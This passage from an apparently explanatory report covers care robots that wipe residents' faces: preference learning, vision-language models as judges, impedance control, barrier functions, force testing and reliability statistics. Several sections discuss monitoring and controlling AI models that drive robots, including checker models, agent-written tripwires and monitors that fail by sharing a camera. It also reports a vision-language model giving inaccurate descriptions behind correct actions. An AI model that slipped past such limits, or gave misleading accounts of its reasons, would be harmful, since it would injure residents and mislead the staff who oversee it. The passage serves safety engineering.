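For example, a developer would otherwise have to guess the weight w that the robot with the plates gives to the resident's comfort. The planner's penalty was 4 + 0.91w for the path in front of her and 5 + 0.20w for the path behind her. If a nurse takes the path behind, w must be above about 1.4, assuming the nurse weighs the same things as the planner. Suppose a trolley later makes the path behind 6 metres long, without bringing it any closer to the resident, and the nurse walks in front. Then w must be below about 2.8. The two observations together place w between about 1.4 and 2.8, and the robot can use a weight in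 that range in rooms where nobody has demonstrated anything.

The method can also produce a confident wrong answer. If the nurse went behind the chair to collect a cup, and the developer's list has no feature for cups, the software will attribute the detour to concern for the resident's comfort. Asking the nurse would fix this mistake. A harder problem is that the weights describe the nurse's priorities, including finishing on time, which may differ from the resident's.

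For touch, the robot might learn to minimise a combination of food left on the skin, force and time. If a carer pressed harder on dried soup, the robot would learn to accept some extra force to get the skin clean. As with distance, the developer would still have to set a separate limit on force.

### Choosing between two approach distances

A third method is to ask the person whom the robot approaches or touches. The robot does something in two ways, she says which she liked better, and software scores each version to fit her answers. The robot then uses the highest-scoring version, or tries another pair if the scores are still uncertain.

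The standard way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two versions. Suppose the robot stops either 0.9 or 0.6 metres from a resident before asking its question. She compares the two distances ten times and prefers 0.9 metres eight times. If the score for 0.6 metres is 0, the best-fitting score for 0.9 metres is ln(8/2), or about 1.39. Since exp(1.39) is about 4, the formula gives a probability of 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, that she will choose the longer distance.

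With only ten answers, her true rate of choosing 0.9 metres could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The scores are only relative, because adding 5 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. A resident who enjoys the robot's company and one who can't stand it at either distance could therefore give the same ten answers. The robot should let her answer "neither", and her choice between two touches should never count as permission for either.

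Chappuis, Bellegarda and Ijspeert tested this method on handshakes in *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (2024). A four-legged robot sat down and held out a front foot, and 25 people aged 20 to 35 shook it. The handshakes differed in how far and how quickly the foot moved, and in how stiffly it resisted. The score was a weighted sum of these three features, so each choice also gave information about handshakes the person hadn't tried.

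After ten comparisons, 19 people were happy with the handshake the software chose for them, five were neutral and one was displeased. When the researchers slightly altered one feature of that handshake, people preferred the original 71.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten comparisons were therefore enough to find a handshake most people liked, though not always their favorite.

People started each handshake by grasping the foot, which makes handshakes an easier case than face wiping. Ten comparisons also take 20 handshakes, and a resident would not want 20 face wipes in a row. A care robot could compare two wipes a day, one after lunch and one after dinner, but by the tenth day the resident may have a cold or a sore lip that changes which wipe they prefer.

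### Progress and comfort in dressing

The result of preference learning depends on who makes the choices and what question they answer. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the Bradley-Terry formula to train a robot that pulls a sleeve onto a moving arm. They first recorded 192 attempts with eight people, then compared pairs of images from these attempts. A vision-language model provided 4,000 labels by judging how well each image showed the jacket going onto the arm. Another 4,000 labels favoured the later image.

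The resulting score measures progress in dressing but not the wearer's comfort, so the researchers added a separate penalty for high force. They measured comfort only afterwards, in 264 trials with 12 people aged 21 to 39. After each trial, participants rated statements such as "The dressing process was comfortable for me" from 1 to 7. They typically agreed that the new method was comfortable and used appropriate force, while two older methods got median ratings of 4 and 5. Each trial stopped if the force exceeded 18 newtons or the participant asked to stop.

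In a simulated comparison, the full method, which scores outcomes and so can learn even from bad attempts, covered 64% of the upper arm on average. A version that instead imitated the recorded attempts covered 45%, probably because many of them were poor.

The force a robot uses is only a partial guide to whether a person is comfortable. *Soft and Compliant Contact-Rich Hair Manipulation and Care* (2025) asked people about both force and comfort after a robot handled their hair. They preferred the new system's use of force to a comparison system's in all three tasks, but giving the robot force feedback made no significant difference to their comfort. A developer who wants to know whether a resident is comfortable should ask about comfort directly.

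### Learning without practising on residents

A robot that learns by trial and error makes some of its errors while touching people. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* therefore separates safe exploration, which limits unsafe actions while the robot is learning, from safe execution afterwards. Developers can cap the robot's force during learning and run the riskiest experiments in simulation.

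*PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies how a robot can learn people's limits on touch during bed bathing, when its arm may rest on someone's stomach while its hand washes a shoulder. Easing the pressure on one body part can increase it on another, so the robot has to learn which body part's limit to prioritize.

They started with a survey of 98 people aged 32 to 77, many with disabilities or limited mobility. Respondents indicated where on the body, out of 37 regions, they would be comfortable with a robot's touch. For physical assistance, they most often chose the arms, hands and back. The researchers turned the answers into a starting force limit for each region:

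comfort limit = 0.7 × pain limit × (how often people chose this region / how often they chose the most popular one)

If a region has a pain limit of 50 newtons and people chose it half as often as the most popular region, its comfort limit is 0.7 × 50 × 0.5 = 17.5 newtons. This is sensibly cautious, but it only lowers the force allowed on regions that people chose less often. Someone who left a region out may have meant that the robot shouldn't touch it at all.

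The robot then adjusts these limits to the person. If she says "my stomach hurts a bit", it lowers the limit for her stomach and withdraws to a safe position. It tests new priorities on a simulated copy of her body and resumes the wash once it finds a set that works. In a trial with eight people without visible mobility problems, seven preferred this method to one that only reordered the robot's priorities whenever a force exceeded its limit. They also rated it higher for safety and comfort. In a separate test, 10 of 11 people would rather describe a discomfort in words than give the robot a force in newtons.

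Simulation reduces the number of bad touches but can't eliminate them. The simulated body doesn't feel pain, so the robot learns that a touch was too hard only after the real person has complained. Simulation is also inexact. Hao and colleagues first trained their dressing robot without force data because simulators couldn't realistically model the forces between clothing and a moving arm. A safer procedure for the face wipe would start with very light pressure and increase it in small steps only when the resident asks for a firmer wipe, so that the first few wipes might be ineffective but wouldn't be painful.

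The robot also has to make the right change. In a trial from *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), the robot slowed down when the user reported pain, slowed further at the user's request, and abandoned the task when it couldn't go any slower, but the force stayed about the same. If the sleeve had been pinching the user's elbow, slowing down would only have prolonged the pain.

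### How little touch the training data contain

Robots learn most of their general skills from large sets of recordings, which seem to include very little touching of people. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) says that developers usually collect such data with no person present. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) agrees and adds that the people who most need a robot's help appear least often in the data. Both papers describe the data in general terms and don't count touches, but the small size of the specialised collections is consistent with what they say. RT-1, a well-known robot model, was trained on about 130,000 demonstrations, while the bathing study has 128 recordings. *TACTIC* (2026) collected 100 expert demonstrations of rolling a body onto its side and 100 of repositioning a limb.

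Training VLAs on recordings that include people helps them work around people, but may also train them to avoid the contact that care requires. Song and colleagues recorded 10,563 episodes in which a person shared the robot's workspace. Two VLAs trained on part of this collection generally did better around people than those trained on recordings of the robot alone, especially when person and robot worked side by side. However, the operators pulled the robot's arms back whenever a collision was likely, and the tests counted any collision with the person as a failure. A VLA that thoroughly learned to avoid contact would pull the cloth away as it neared the resident's chin.

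Researchers are starting to record how people give care. *RFM-HRI* (2026) describes OpenRoboCare, a collection of video, gaze and touch recordings of occupational therapists demonstrating everyday care. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), researchers plan to have care providers teach a robot assistive tasks over several visits and to release the data.

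Until such collections are much larger, a developer can leave the contact to a person. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets an ordinary VLA make the large reaching movements and asks the user to step in for the contact, where VLAs tend to fail. For the face wipe, the robot could bring the cloth near the resident's chin and let her guide it from there. This wouldn't help the residents who most need the robot, those who can't move their arms.

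### Vision-language models as stand-ins for human judgement

Collecting people's judgements is slow, so developers would like a model to supply them. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with a rubbish bin on wheels in a university café. Over five days, a hidden operator drove the robot towards people 106 times, sometimes from behind or in the middle of a conversation, but it never touched anyone. Two experts labelled each two-second clip of the video with whether the robot should approach, leave, or keep testing the person's interest.

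In the automated version, simple software watched for a person to glance at the robot, or for the robot to come within 1.2 metres of someone who hadn't glanced at it. When either happened, the software sent the clip to a VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote five independent descriptions of the person's behaviour, reconciled them and chose an action. If the descriptions disagreed too much, the robot kept testing.

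On recordings of 30 encounters, the VLM chose a suitable action for 73% to 74% of the 108 clips triggered by a glance, depending on how it reconciled its descriptions. It correctly handled 14 of the 17 clips triggered by distance. But only 60% of its descriptions of the glance clips were accurate, so it sometimes chose the right action for the wrong reason. These descriptions could mislead staff who later use them to find out why a robot approached someone.

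An expert who had helped label the recordings judged whether the choices were "suitable"; the people in the café did not. The score therefore reflects how well the VLM could stand in for a skilled robot operator, but not for the person being approached. The labels also favour earlier action. When the two experts disagreed about when the robot could decide, the researchers used the earlier time, although the later one would be safer for touch.

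Mistakes did little harm in the café, where Bu and colleagues observed that people who had dismissed the robot with a look would do so again if it kept coming. If a robot misses a resident's first look, she may already have a cloth on her face when she gives the second. Newer VLMs may well be more accurate, but a developer should still use them to spot possible reasons to stop, and get permission from the resident.

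### Adjusting a trained VLA to one person

A robot that has learned that a resident prefers slow movements still needs a way to make its vision-language-action model (VLA) produce them. Collecting new demonstrations for each resident would take too long. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found directions in a VLA's internal activations that correspond to concepts such as speed. Changing the activations along these directions alters how the robot moves, without further training.

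Steering of this kind is not yet dependable. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) tried to make a VLA carry objects higher in simulated tabletop tasks. Adding the word "high" to the instruction had almost no effect. Changing the model's internal activity lowered the carrying height on two tasks and cut success on eight others from 96% to 63%. Training 256 new parameters in the 7-billion-parameter model worked much better, raising the objects by about 12 centimetres with 92% success. But success on the eight tasks left out of training fell to 24%, and the researchers had to weaken the adjustment to recover it.

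No people were present in these tasks, so the results don't show whether steering can keep a robot's hand farther from a face. They suggest that a developer who uses steering to slow a robot down for one resident should check that it can still do its other tasks. A speed limit in the controller is a simpler way to get slow movements.

### Tolerated touch and imagined preferences

A resident may sit still while a robot wipes her because she is content, or because she has given up objecting. These look the same, so a robot that learns only from her behaviour will learn in both cases that she likes being wiped. In the Cody study, all participants accepted a second touch even though their positive feelings had declined.

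Asking people beforehand avoids this problem, and researchers often do so by having them imagine a situation and choose what they would prefer. However, Newman (2024) points out in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors* that people may not prefer the same thing in the situation itself. For touch, Madan and colleagues note that comfort depends on pressure, speed and duration, which are hard to imagine, and that it changes with posture, clothing and tiredness. A resident who tells a nurse in the morning that the robot may wipe her face may find it uncomfortable when it does.

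Newman proposes that robots learn from people's natural behaviour during a task. This suits the household chores in the thesis, such as setting a table, because a person who dislikes where the robot put a fork can move it. It suits touch less well, because a frail resident whose face is being wiped can't easily correct the robot's arm and may not want to seem difficult. The robot should therefore also ask her how the wipe feels, both during it and just after, while she still remembers. Someone other than the robot or the nurse who sent it should occasionally ask whether she would rather have a person do it. She is more likely to admit that she dislikes the robot if she knows that someone else will still clean her face.

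The robot could also show a resident what it has learned. Wu and colleagues have a language model turn a user's stated preferences into constraints on the robot's movement, such as keeping out of the user's view of the television while feeding them. The robot satisfies these constraints when it can but may relax them, so they suit preferences but not refusals. A system like this could write out its constraints in plain language. If a resident reads "You like a firm wipe, and you don't need me to ask first", she may agree with the first half and be appalled by the second. Correcting the list would bring the robot closer to what she endorses than another month of watching her would. If a resident has advanced dementia, staff would have to check the list for her.

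## Limits enforced outside the model

A resident can correct what a robot has learned about her, but the correction helps only if the robot's arm then follows it. Some limits have to hold even when the model makes a mistake. An enforced limit is one that holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the sensors and hardware work.

One way to recognise a limit enforced outside the model is to ask whether it would still hold if a random number generator replaced the model. If the motor controller caps the arm's push at 5 newtons, the arm would move randomly but still wouldn't press harder than that. The instruction "Wipe gently" would have no effect, and neither would a preference for soft strokes that a VLA had learned from carers.

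A distance limit is more dependable if it has its own sensor. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, one depth camera, which is not safety-rated, supplies distances both to the language model and to the software that monitors the model's compliance. If such a camera places a person half a metre too far away, the model and the monitor both use the wrong distance.

### Why large models are too slow

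*LEASH* cites an NVIDIA report in which each call to GPT-6 Astra took about 285 times as long as a call to π0.5, a VLA made for controlling robots. *AgentRoboCritic* measured nearly the same ratio across 74 tasks that both models attempted, with median decision times of 31.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 0.11 seconds for π0.5. GPT-6 Astra's decision times ranged from 4.8 to 46.8 seconds across the middle half of the tasks.

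These delays add up over a task. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.82 minutes per attempt on one set of simulated tasks, about nine times as long as specialised models. On real robots, some tasks took around 20 minutes because the model had to correct failed attempts.

In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot reports using GPT-6 Astra to control a robot's locomotion for 30 seconds of simulated time. This took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. Galbot paused the simulated physics during each call, but a real robot could fall while waiting for the model's response.

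Contact with skin requires much faster reactions. Suppose an arm with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre has reached a resident's cheek, and its target position keeps moving inward at 10 centimetres per second. The force rises by 2,000 × 0.1 = 200 newtons per second. After 45 milliseconds it passes 9 newtons, the level at which the most sensitive Mainz volunteers felt pain. A controller that runs 1,000 times a second can react after the force has risen by 0.2 newtons. π0.5 could react only after a rise of 22 newtons, and GPT-6 Astra only after the arm had finished its movement.

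General models are good at noticing a failure and trying again. In *AgentRoboCritic*, about half of GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts included at least one failed action. This skill helps when a robot has dropped a block, but if the robot bruises someone while wiping their skin, wiping more gently the second time doesn't undo the injury.

Models will probably get faster, but a successor to GPT-6 Astra that was 100 times as fast would still take about a third of a second to decide, which is more than 300 cycles of the controller. Even a model as fast as the controller would sometimes be wrong, so a developer would still want a limit that doesn't depend on the model's output.

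### Making the arm yield

Impedance control makes a robot arm yield like a spring and damper when it meets resistance. In one direction, the controller aims for this force:

F = K(x₀ − x) + D(v₀ − v)

Here x₀ and x are the hand's target and actual positions, in metres, and v₀ and v are its target and actual velocities. The stiffness K, in newtons per metre, sets how hard the arm pushes for each metre the hand is from its target. The damping D, in newton-seconds per metre, resists differences between the two velocities and keeps the arm from bouncing.

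When the cloth rests on the resident's chin, both velocities are zero and only the spring exerts force. With K at 400 newtons per metre and a target one centimetre beneath the skin, the arm pushes with 4 newtons. Damping adds to this force when she moves towards the arm. A common formula for damping is 2ζ√(KM), where M is the arm's effective mass and ζ is a constant of about 0.7. For the 12-kilogram arm in the earlier example, this gives about 97 newton-seconds per metre. If she leans into the cloth at 5 centimetres per second, the damper adds 97 × 0.05, or nearly 5 newtons, which more than doubles the push.

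A soft spring does not limit the force by itself, since a target 10 centimetres too deep still produces 40 newtons. The developer also has to cap the force the controller may request, however deep the target is. The cap should apply to the sum of the spring and damping terms, because a cap on the spring term alone would miss the extra push when the person leans forward. The robot still needs a speed limit, because the arm's mass adds to the force in the first instant of contact.

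### A limit on distance

Impedance control determines what happens after contact. To keep the robot from getting too close in the first place, engineers can use a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that the controller checks at every step to keep the robot inside a safe set. For distance, the function is

h = d − d_min

where d is the distance between the robot's hand and the person's face, and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. The robot is in the safe set as long as h is zero or more. The controller also requires that h never shrink faster than α × h, where α is a constant that the developer chooses. If the person is still, h shrinks at the robot's approach speed v, so the condition becomes

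v ≤ α(d − d_min)

The hand must slow down as it gets closer. Suppose d_min is 0.30 metres, α is 1 per second, and the model commands a constant approach speed of 0.50 metres per second.

| Distance d | Highest permitted approach speed | What the hand does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30 m | 1.00 m/s | Approaches at 0.50 m/s, as requested |
| 0.80 m | 0.50 m/s | Approaches at 0.50 m/s, as requested |
| 0.50 m | 0.20 m/s | Slows to 0.20 m/s |
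| 0.30 m | 0 | Stops |
| 0.20 m | −0.10 m/s | Backs away at 0.10 m/s |

The controller does not change the model's command until the hand is 0.80 metres away, then replaces it with the nearest speed that satisfies the condition. The last row applies if the resident has leaned forward. While she is still moving, the controller must subtract her speed from the limit. If she leans in at 0.20 metres per second when the hand is 0.50 metres away, the hand's permitted speed falls from 0.20 metres per second to zero.

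The constant α determines how late and how hard the robot brakes. With α at 1, the robot starts to slow down at 0.80 metres, initially decelerating at 0.5 metres per second squared. With α at 5, it keeps going at full speed until 0.40 metres and then brakes five times as hard. The limit holds only if the robot can brake that hard, and any sensor delay leaves it less distance to brake.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that stopping is always safe for a machine that stands firmly by itself, but a humanoid can fall if it stops too abruptly. How quickly it can stop also depends on where it is in its stride, so the paper recommends calculating safety distances from the worst case, when the robot has only one foot on the ground. For a robot walking towards a resident's chair, this means a smaller α or a larger d_min.

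### When the task is to touch

With the minimum distance d_min set to 30 centimetres, the robot can't wipe the resident's chin. With d_min set to zero, the permitted speed falls to zero as the cloth approaches her, so it never quite reaches her. Even if the cloth does touch her skin, the distance is zero whether the robot presses with 1 newton or 50, so the robot needs a limit on force instead.

The same mathematics works for force if h is the force still available before the limit:

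h = F_max − F

If the arm, cloth and flesh together have a stiffness K, moving the target inward at speed v raises the force by Kv each second. The condition is then

v ≤ α(F_max − F) / K

With a limit of 5 newtons, a stiffness of 400 newtons per metre and α at 10 per second, the target may move inward at up to 12.5 centimetres per second when the cloth first touches the skin. At 4 newtons it may move at up to 2.5 centimetres per second, and at 5 newtons it has to stop. If the resident leans in and raises the force to 6 newtons, the target has to retreat.

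Only the hand with the cloth needs this exception, so the distance limits on the robot's elbow and other hand can stay in force during the wipe. Another barrier can keep the cloth a few centimetres from her eyes, if the robot can locate them.

The developer also has to decide what can switch the hand from one limit to the other. If the orchestrator can do it with a tool call, the distance limit no longer passes the random-number test, because a random output could switch it off. The remaining limit is weaker. It prevents most injuries but allows the robot to touch anyone softly at any time. A stricter design ties the switch to a signal that the model can't produce, such as a button the resident presses.

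### Letting a model choose the numbers

No single force limit or stiffness suits every task, because a robot soft enough to wipe a face may be too soft to push a wheelchair. A model can recognise the task and choose both values, and the controller applies them.

Most VLAs output positions, and the arm moves to each one without taking contact forces into account. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CompliantVLA-adaptor*, kept the VLA but put an impedance controller beneath it. The system works at three speeds:

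1. About once a second, a VLM such as GPT-4o mini receives images from two cameras, the instruction and the force readings. It classifies the moment as free motion, approach, contact or retreat, and chooses a stiffness for each of three directions.
2. About three times a second, the VLA outputs the next movement.
3. A thousand times a second, the controller reads the force sensor and adjusts the arm. If the force exceeds a safe threshold, it multiplies the VLM's stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1, and sets the damping to match.

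The researchers tested this with three VLAs on eight simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. An attempt failed if the force exceeded 30 newtons three times in a row. The average success rate rose from 9.86% to 17.29%, with gains on seven of the eight tasks. The remaining failures were mostly due to slips and small misalignments rather than excessive force. A real arm also used a stiffness of 400 to 600 newtons per metre to wipe a whiteboard and 800 to 1,000 to push a 3-kilogram box. None of the tasks involved touching a person.

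The VLM might misclassify contact with a resident's cheek as free motion. Because the prompt specifies the highest stiffness for free motion, the VLM might then set it to 1,000 newtons per metre when 400 would have been suitable. With the target one centimetre beneath the skin, the arm would push with 10 newtons instead of 4. A controller with the 30-newton threshold used in the experiments would not intervene, although 10 newtons could hurt a sensitive person.

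If the target is 5 centimetres too deep, the force rises toward 50 newtons and the controller intervenes. It can cut the stiffness to 200 newtons per metre, which reduces the force to 10 newtons. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that a slow VLM doesn't endanger safety, because the fast controller handles abnormal contact. They are right about large errors, but the developer has to choose a threshold suited to skin instead of drawers. The controller also can't reduce the stiffness below a fifth of the VLM's choice, so a target 20 centimetres too deep would still produce 40 newtons. The system needs a separate cap on force to meet the definition of an enforced limit.

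The prompt also instructs the VLM to make the arm softer along its direction of motion and stiffer at right angles to it. This keeps a peg or drawer aligned, but when a cloth moves across a resident's chin, it makes the arm stiffer in the direction that points into the face. A developer who reused the prompt for wiping would have to reverse this rule.

The VLM does less harm if its misreading makes the arm too soft. The cloth then slides over dried soup without removing it, and the robot or a nurse has to try again.

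Models can also write the conditions for stopping. In *Tripwire* (2026), an AI agent programs its own interrupts, called tripwires, for a robot that a person may disturb. Across 168 scenes, one robot policy touched the person in 86 episodes on its own, in 66 with an agent that didn't use tripwires, and in 32 with an agent that did. However, with tripwires, 42% of episodes with a person present ended with no contact but the task unfinished, compared with 27% when no person was there.

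The results depended on which model wrote the tripwires. In a comparison on 40 scenes, the robot touched the person in 9 when GPT-6.1 Sol wrote them and in 17 when Claude Opus 5.5 did. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about half as many tripwires per episode. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol without tripwires touched the person in 13. Enforcing a limit with fast software therefore doesn't help if the model has chosen the wrong limit or left one out.

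For the face wipe, a developer could let the model set a stiffness between 100 and 400 newtons per metre and a force limit of up to 5 newtons, and have the controller reject any values outside these ranges. Bad or even random choices could then make the wipe ineffective or unpleasant, but the robot would not push with more than 5 newtons.

### The stop in Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind describes a stop for its robots near people, which Gemini Robotics ER 2 triggers through what Parada calls "safety tool calls". Google found that the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. If the model fails to detect the person, it doesn't make the call, so this stop is not a limit enforced outside the model.

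Google DeepMind's warning that the stop is not a guaranteed safety-rated system dates from an earlier version, Gemini Robotics 1.5. The company compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, and the other layers are meant to catch what gets through.

A distance limit enforced outside the model can catch the model's mistakes only if the two don't fail in the same situations. Suppose the model misses one approaching person in 20, and a separate distance limit fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail together about once in 20,000 approaches. But if both depend on the same camera, neither will detect a person the camera can't see.

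Google reports that ER 2 outperforms version 1.6 and other frontier models on its Human Proximity benchmark, which tests how well models detect people nearby. The ranking is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the model misses someone or how late it reacts, which a care home needs to know. Google does report that on a related skill, finding when an event happens in a video, ER 2 was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A robot approaching at half a metre per second would travel 48 centimetres in that time.

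DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for models that act as orchestrators, alongside the July models. It tests whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls, correctly judges whether a task is physically possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Google says it also covers enforcing safety constraints and monitoring the surroundings. In the face wipe example, an orchestrator that asks a nurse about a possible wound is safer than one that guesses. But the benchmark measures a model's judgement, and even a perfect score wouldn't mean that limits are enforced outside the model.

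Automatically restarting after a stop also needs care when the task involves touch. If a resident pushes the robot away and then leans back, the area around her is clear again, but she hasn't agreed to another wipe. The robot should ask her before it resumes.

### A gentle touch that nobody wanted

Suppose a resident is dozing in her chair with a clean face, and the robot strokes her cheek with a soft cloth for five seconds, pushing with 2 newtons and moving at 4 centimetres per second. The hand slows down as it approaches, the arm yields to her skin, and the cloth stays away from her eyes. The robot has kept every limit described so far, but she would have good reason to be angry if she woke up.

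Limits on force, speed or distance, however tight, can't allow one touch and block another that differs only in its apparent purpose. The robot nurse Cody touched everyone in the same way, but people objected far more often when it talked about comfort than when it talked about cleaning.

A controller does not measure purpose, permission or meaning. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* calls a rule context-dependent if it relies on properties that "no measured state variable captures directly". One example is a rule against handing someone a tool blade-first. *LEASH* notes that control barrier functions cover only hazards that engineers can specify in advance as limits on the robot's state. Such a function can prevent every collision and still let the robot drop a phone into a bowl of water.

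A second model can check the one controlling the robot. *LEASH* uses a fast decision model to review the task, each action and some operations that can't be undone, such as opening the gripper. This model returns a safety score instead of writing text. Checks by a general model, GPT-6 Luna, had taken about 20 seconds each. With the decision model, tasks took only 1.7% longer on average.

In simulation, these checks reduced the share of GPT-6 Astra's runs that caused or nearly caused harm from 11.2% to zero. When GPT-6 Luna controlled the robot, 12.7% of runs were still harmful. A developer could add a rule that the resident must be awake and have agreed to the touch. The checker might then block the stroke on the sleeping woman's cheek, which no force limit would do. But a model also produces the checker's score, so a mistaken score can let the touch through. The safety policy in *LEASH*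 also requires the checker to protect people from contact with the robot, so a developer would have to rewrite that policy before the robot could wipe anyone.

Another response is to make permission something a controller can measure. The resident could hold a soft ball with a pressure sensor, and the controller would let the cloth come closer than 30 centimetres only while she squeezed it. Refusing would be easier than agreeing, because she would only have to let go, and the controller would then withdraw the hand whatever the model commanded. If she fell asleep, her grip would probably loosen and the robot would leave her alone.

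The controller would still only be checking for a squeeze, which is an imperfect sign of permission. A resident with a stiff hand might grip the ball without meaning anything by it, and one with weak hands might be unable to hold it. Another might squeeze because she wants her chin cleaned, and the robot might stroke her hair instead. If her son squeezed the ball for her, the controller would receive the same signal.

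## How compliance can be verified

Before letting a robot wipe residents' faces, a care home needs evidence that the robot behaves as its developer claims. The right kind of evidence depends on the specific claim.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never exceeds a limit | Its hand never pushes with more than 5 newtons | Force measurements, and an argument that covers the contacts nobody measured |
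| The robot keeps a norm at a measured rate | It asks first in at least 99.9% of wipes | Many independent trials in conditions like those in the home |
| People find its behaviour acceptable | Residents are content to have it wipe them | Answers from the people it touches |

Evidence for one claim about a robot's compliance does little to support the others. A robot that has never pushed too hard may still wipe people who said no. Residents may also be content with a robot that sometimes presses too hard, because the bruises don't appear until evening.

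### Measuring force and pressure

Engineers can check whether a robot stays within force and pressure limits by having it hit a measuring instrument instead of a person. *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires such measurements and does not accept simulations or calculations instead. Engineers may still use simulations to find where collisions are likely. Rejecting calculations seems justified, because *Learning body models* (2022) reports that the formulas in ISO/TS 15066 significantly underestimated some measured impact forces and overestimated others.

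*Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont, 2022) describes the usual instrument, in which a rubber or foam pad backed by a spring imitates how a body part compresses. A sensor records the force at least 1,000 times a second, and a film measures how the pressure is spread over the surface.

In 2023, ISO published a specification for these tests, ISO/PAS 5672. A typical test has five steps:

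1. The engineer chooses a place where the robot could hit or trap someone, and the body part it would reach there.
2. The engineer fits the instrument with a pad and spring that match this body part.
3. To test trapping, the engineer mounts the instrument on a rigid support. To test an impact on a body part that can move away, the engineer either lets the instrument move or fixes it in place and converts the reading, as ISO (2023) sets out.
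4. The robot makes its normal movement and hits the instrument.
5. The engineer compares the first peak with the limit for transient contact, and any force that remains with the limit for quasi-static contact.

The conversion in the third step can make a large difference. In the spring model from ISO/TS 15066, a fixed instrument takes the robot's full effective mass mᵣ, while a head that can move takes only the reduced mass μ. This gives

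force on a free head = measured force × √(μ / mᵣ)

For the 12-kilogram arm and the 4.4-kilogram head in the earlier example, μ is 3.2 kilograms and the square root is 0.52, so a reading of 100 newtons on a fixed instrument corresponds to about 52 newtons on a free head.

The instruments are fairly consistent in good conditions. Zimmermann's team compared three commercial devices and found that their peak force readings differed by 5% on average. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 68 studies and describe larger errors. Moving parts inside an instrument can raise a reading 10% to 25% above the true value, and pressure films can bulge under a sharp object and show false peaks.

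Repeated tests of the same impact can give very different results. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a robot hit the measuring instrument 60 times at 0.4 metres per second. The force averaged 98 newtons, with a spread of 44, and the paper counts this as safe because the limit is 140. But if the spread is a standard deviation and the forces follow a bell curve, about one impact in six exceeded the limit. Some of the variation came from the instrument, which is sensitive to exactly where the robot hits it. Still, the average force is weak evidence that a robot never exceeds a limit, because that depends on its hardest impact.

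These instruments are better suited to measuring collisions than touch during care. The one in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* measures from 20 to 500 newtons and starts recording only when the force reaches 20. It would not record a wipe at 5 newtons, or even one at 9 newtons, a force that hurt the most sensitive Mainz volunteers. A developer would need a more sensitive instrument to check a 5-newton limit.

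ISO/PAS 5672 also leaves out friction and shearing (ISO, 2023), so it has no test for a cloth that drags the skin sideways. It applies to professional use in industry and services, which probably includes care homes. It excludes medical and consumer robots, including the same care-home robot bought for a private house, though engineers may use its methods for them.

### Contacts that nobody listed

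ISO/PAS 5672 explains how to measure a contact but not how to choose which contacts to measure. In a factory, the engineer can work these out from the robot's fixed path. Even then, one measurement is not enough, because the same arm hits harder in some positions than in others. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) therefore measured two arms at several positions and speeds and fitted a function to predict the force elsewhere.

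Engineers can't list every contact to test for a robot with open-ended tasks. For example, covering every combination of 29 body parts, 20 arm positions, 10 objects in the robot's hand and 5 speeds would take 29,000 tests. At ten minutes each, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than two years to run them, and they would still omit any object outside the original ten, such as a hairbrush that a resident later hands the robot.

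The alternative to testing contacts is to test the force limit itself. If a controller caps the force whatever the model requests, an engineer can send it the worst possible commands, such as random movements or a target 20 centimetres beneath the surface, and measure whether the cap holds. This test doesn't require predicting what the model will do.

A force sensor in the robot's wrist can't detect its elbow pressing on a resident's shoulder. A cap on force also doesn't limit pressure. If the robot is holding a fork, 5 newtons through a tip of one square millimetre is 500 newtons per square centimetre, more than four times the limit for the face. A guarantee that the robot will never exceed the cap holds only while the sensors, motors and software work, so the developer also has to show how often these fail.

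### The rule of three

A controller can't enforce a norm such as "ask before every wipe" with a cap, so the developer has to count how often the robot follows it. Even if the robot asks first in all of 300 trial wipes, its true failure rate may be above zero, because a robot that rarely fails can pass 300 trials by luck.

If the robot fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

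(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

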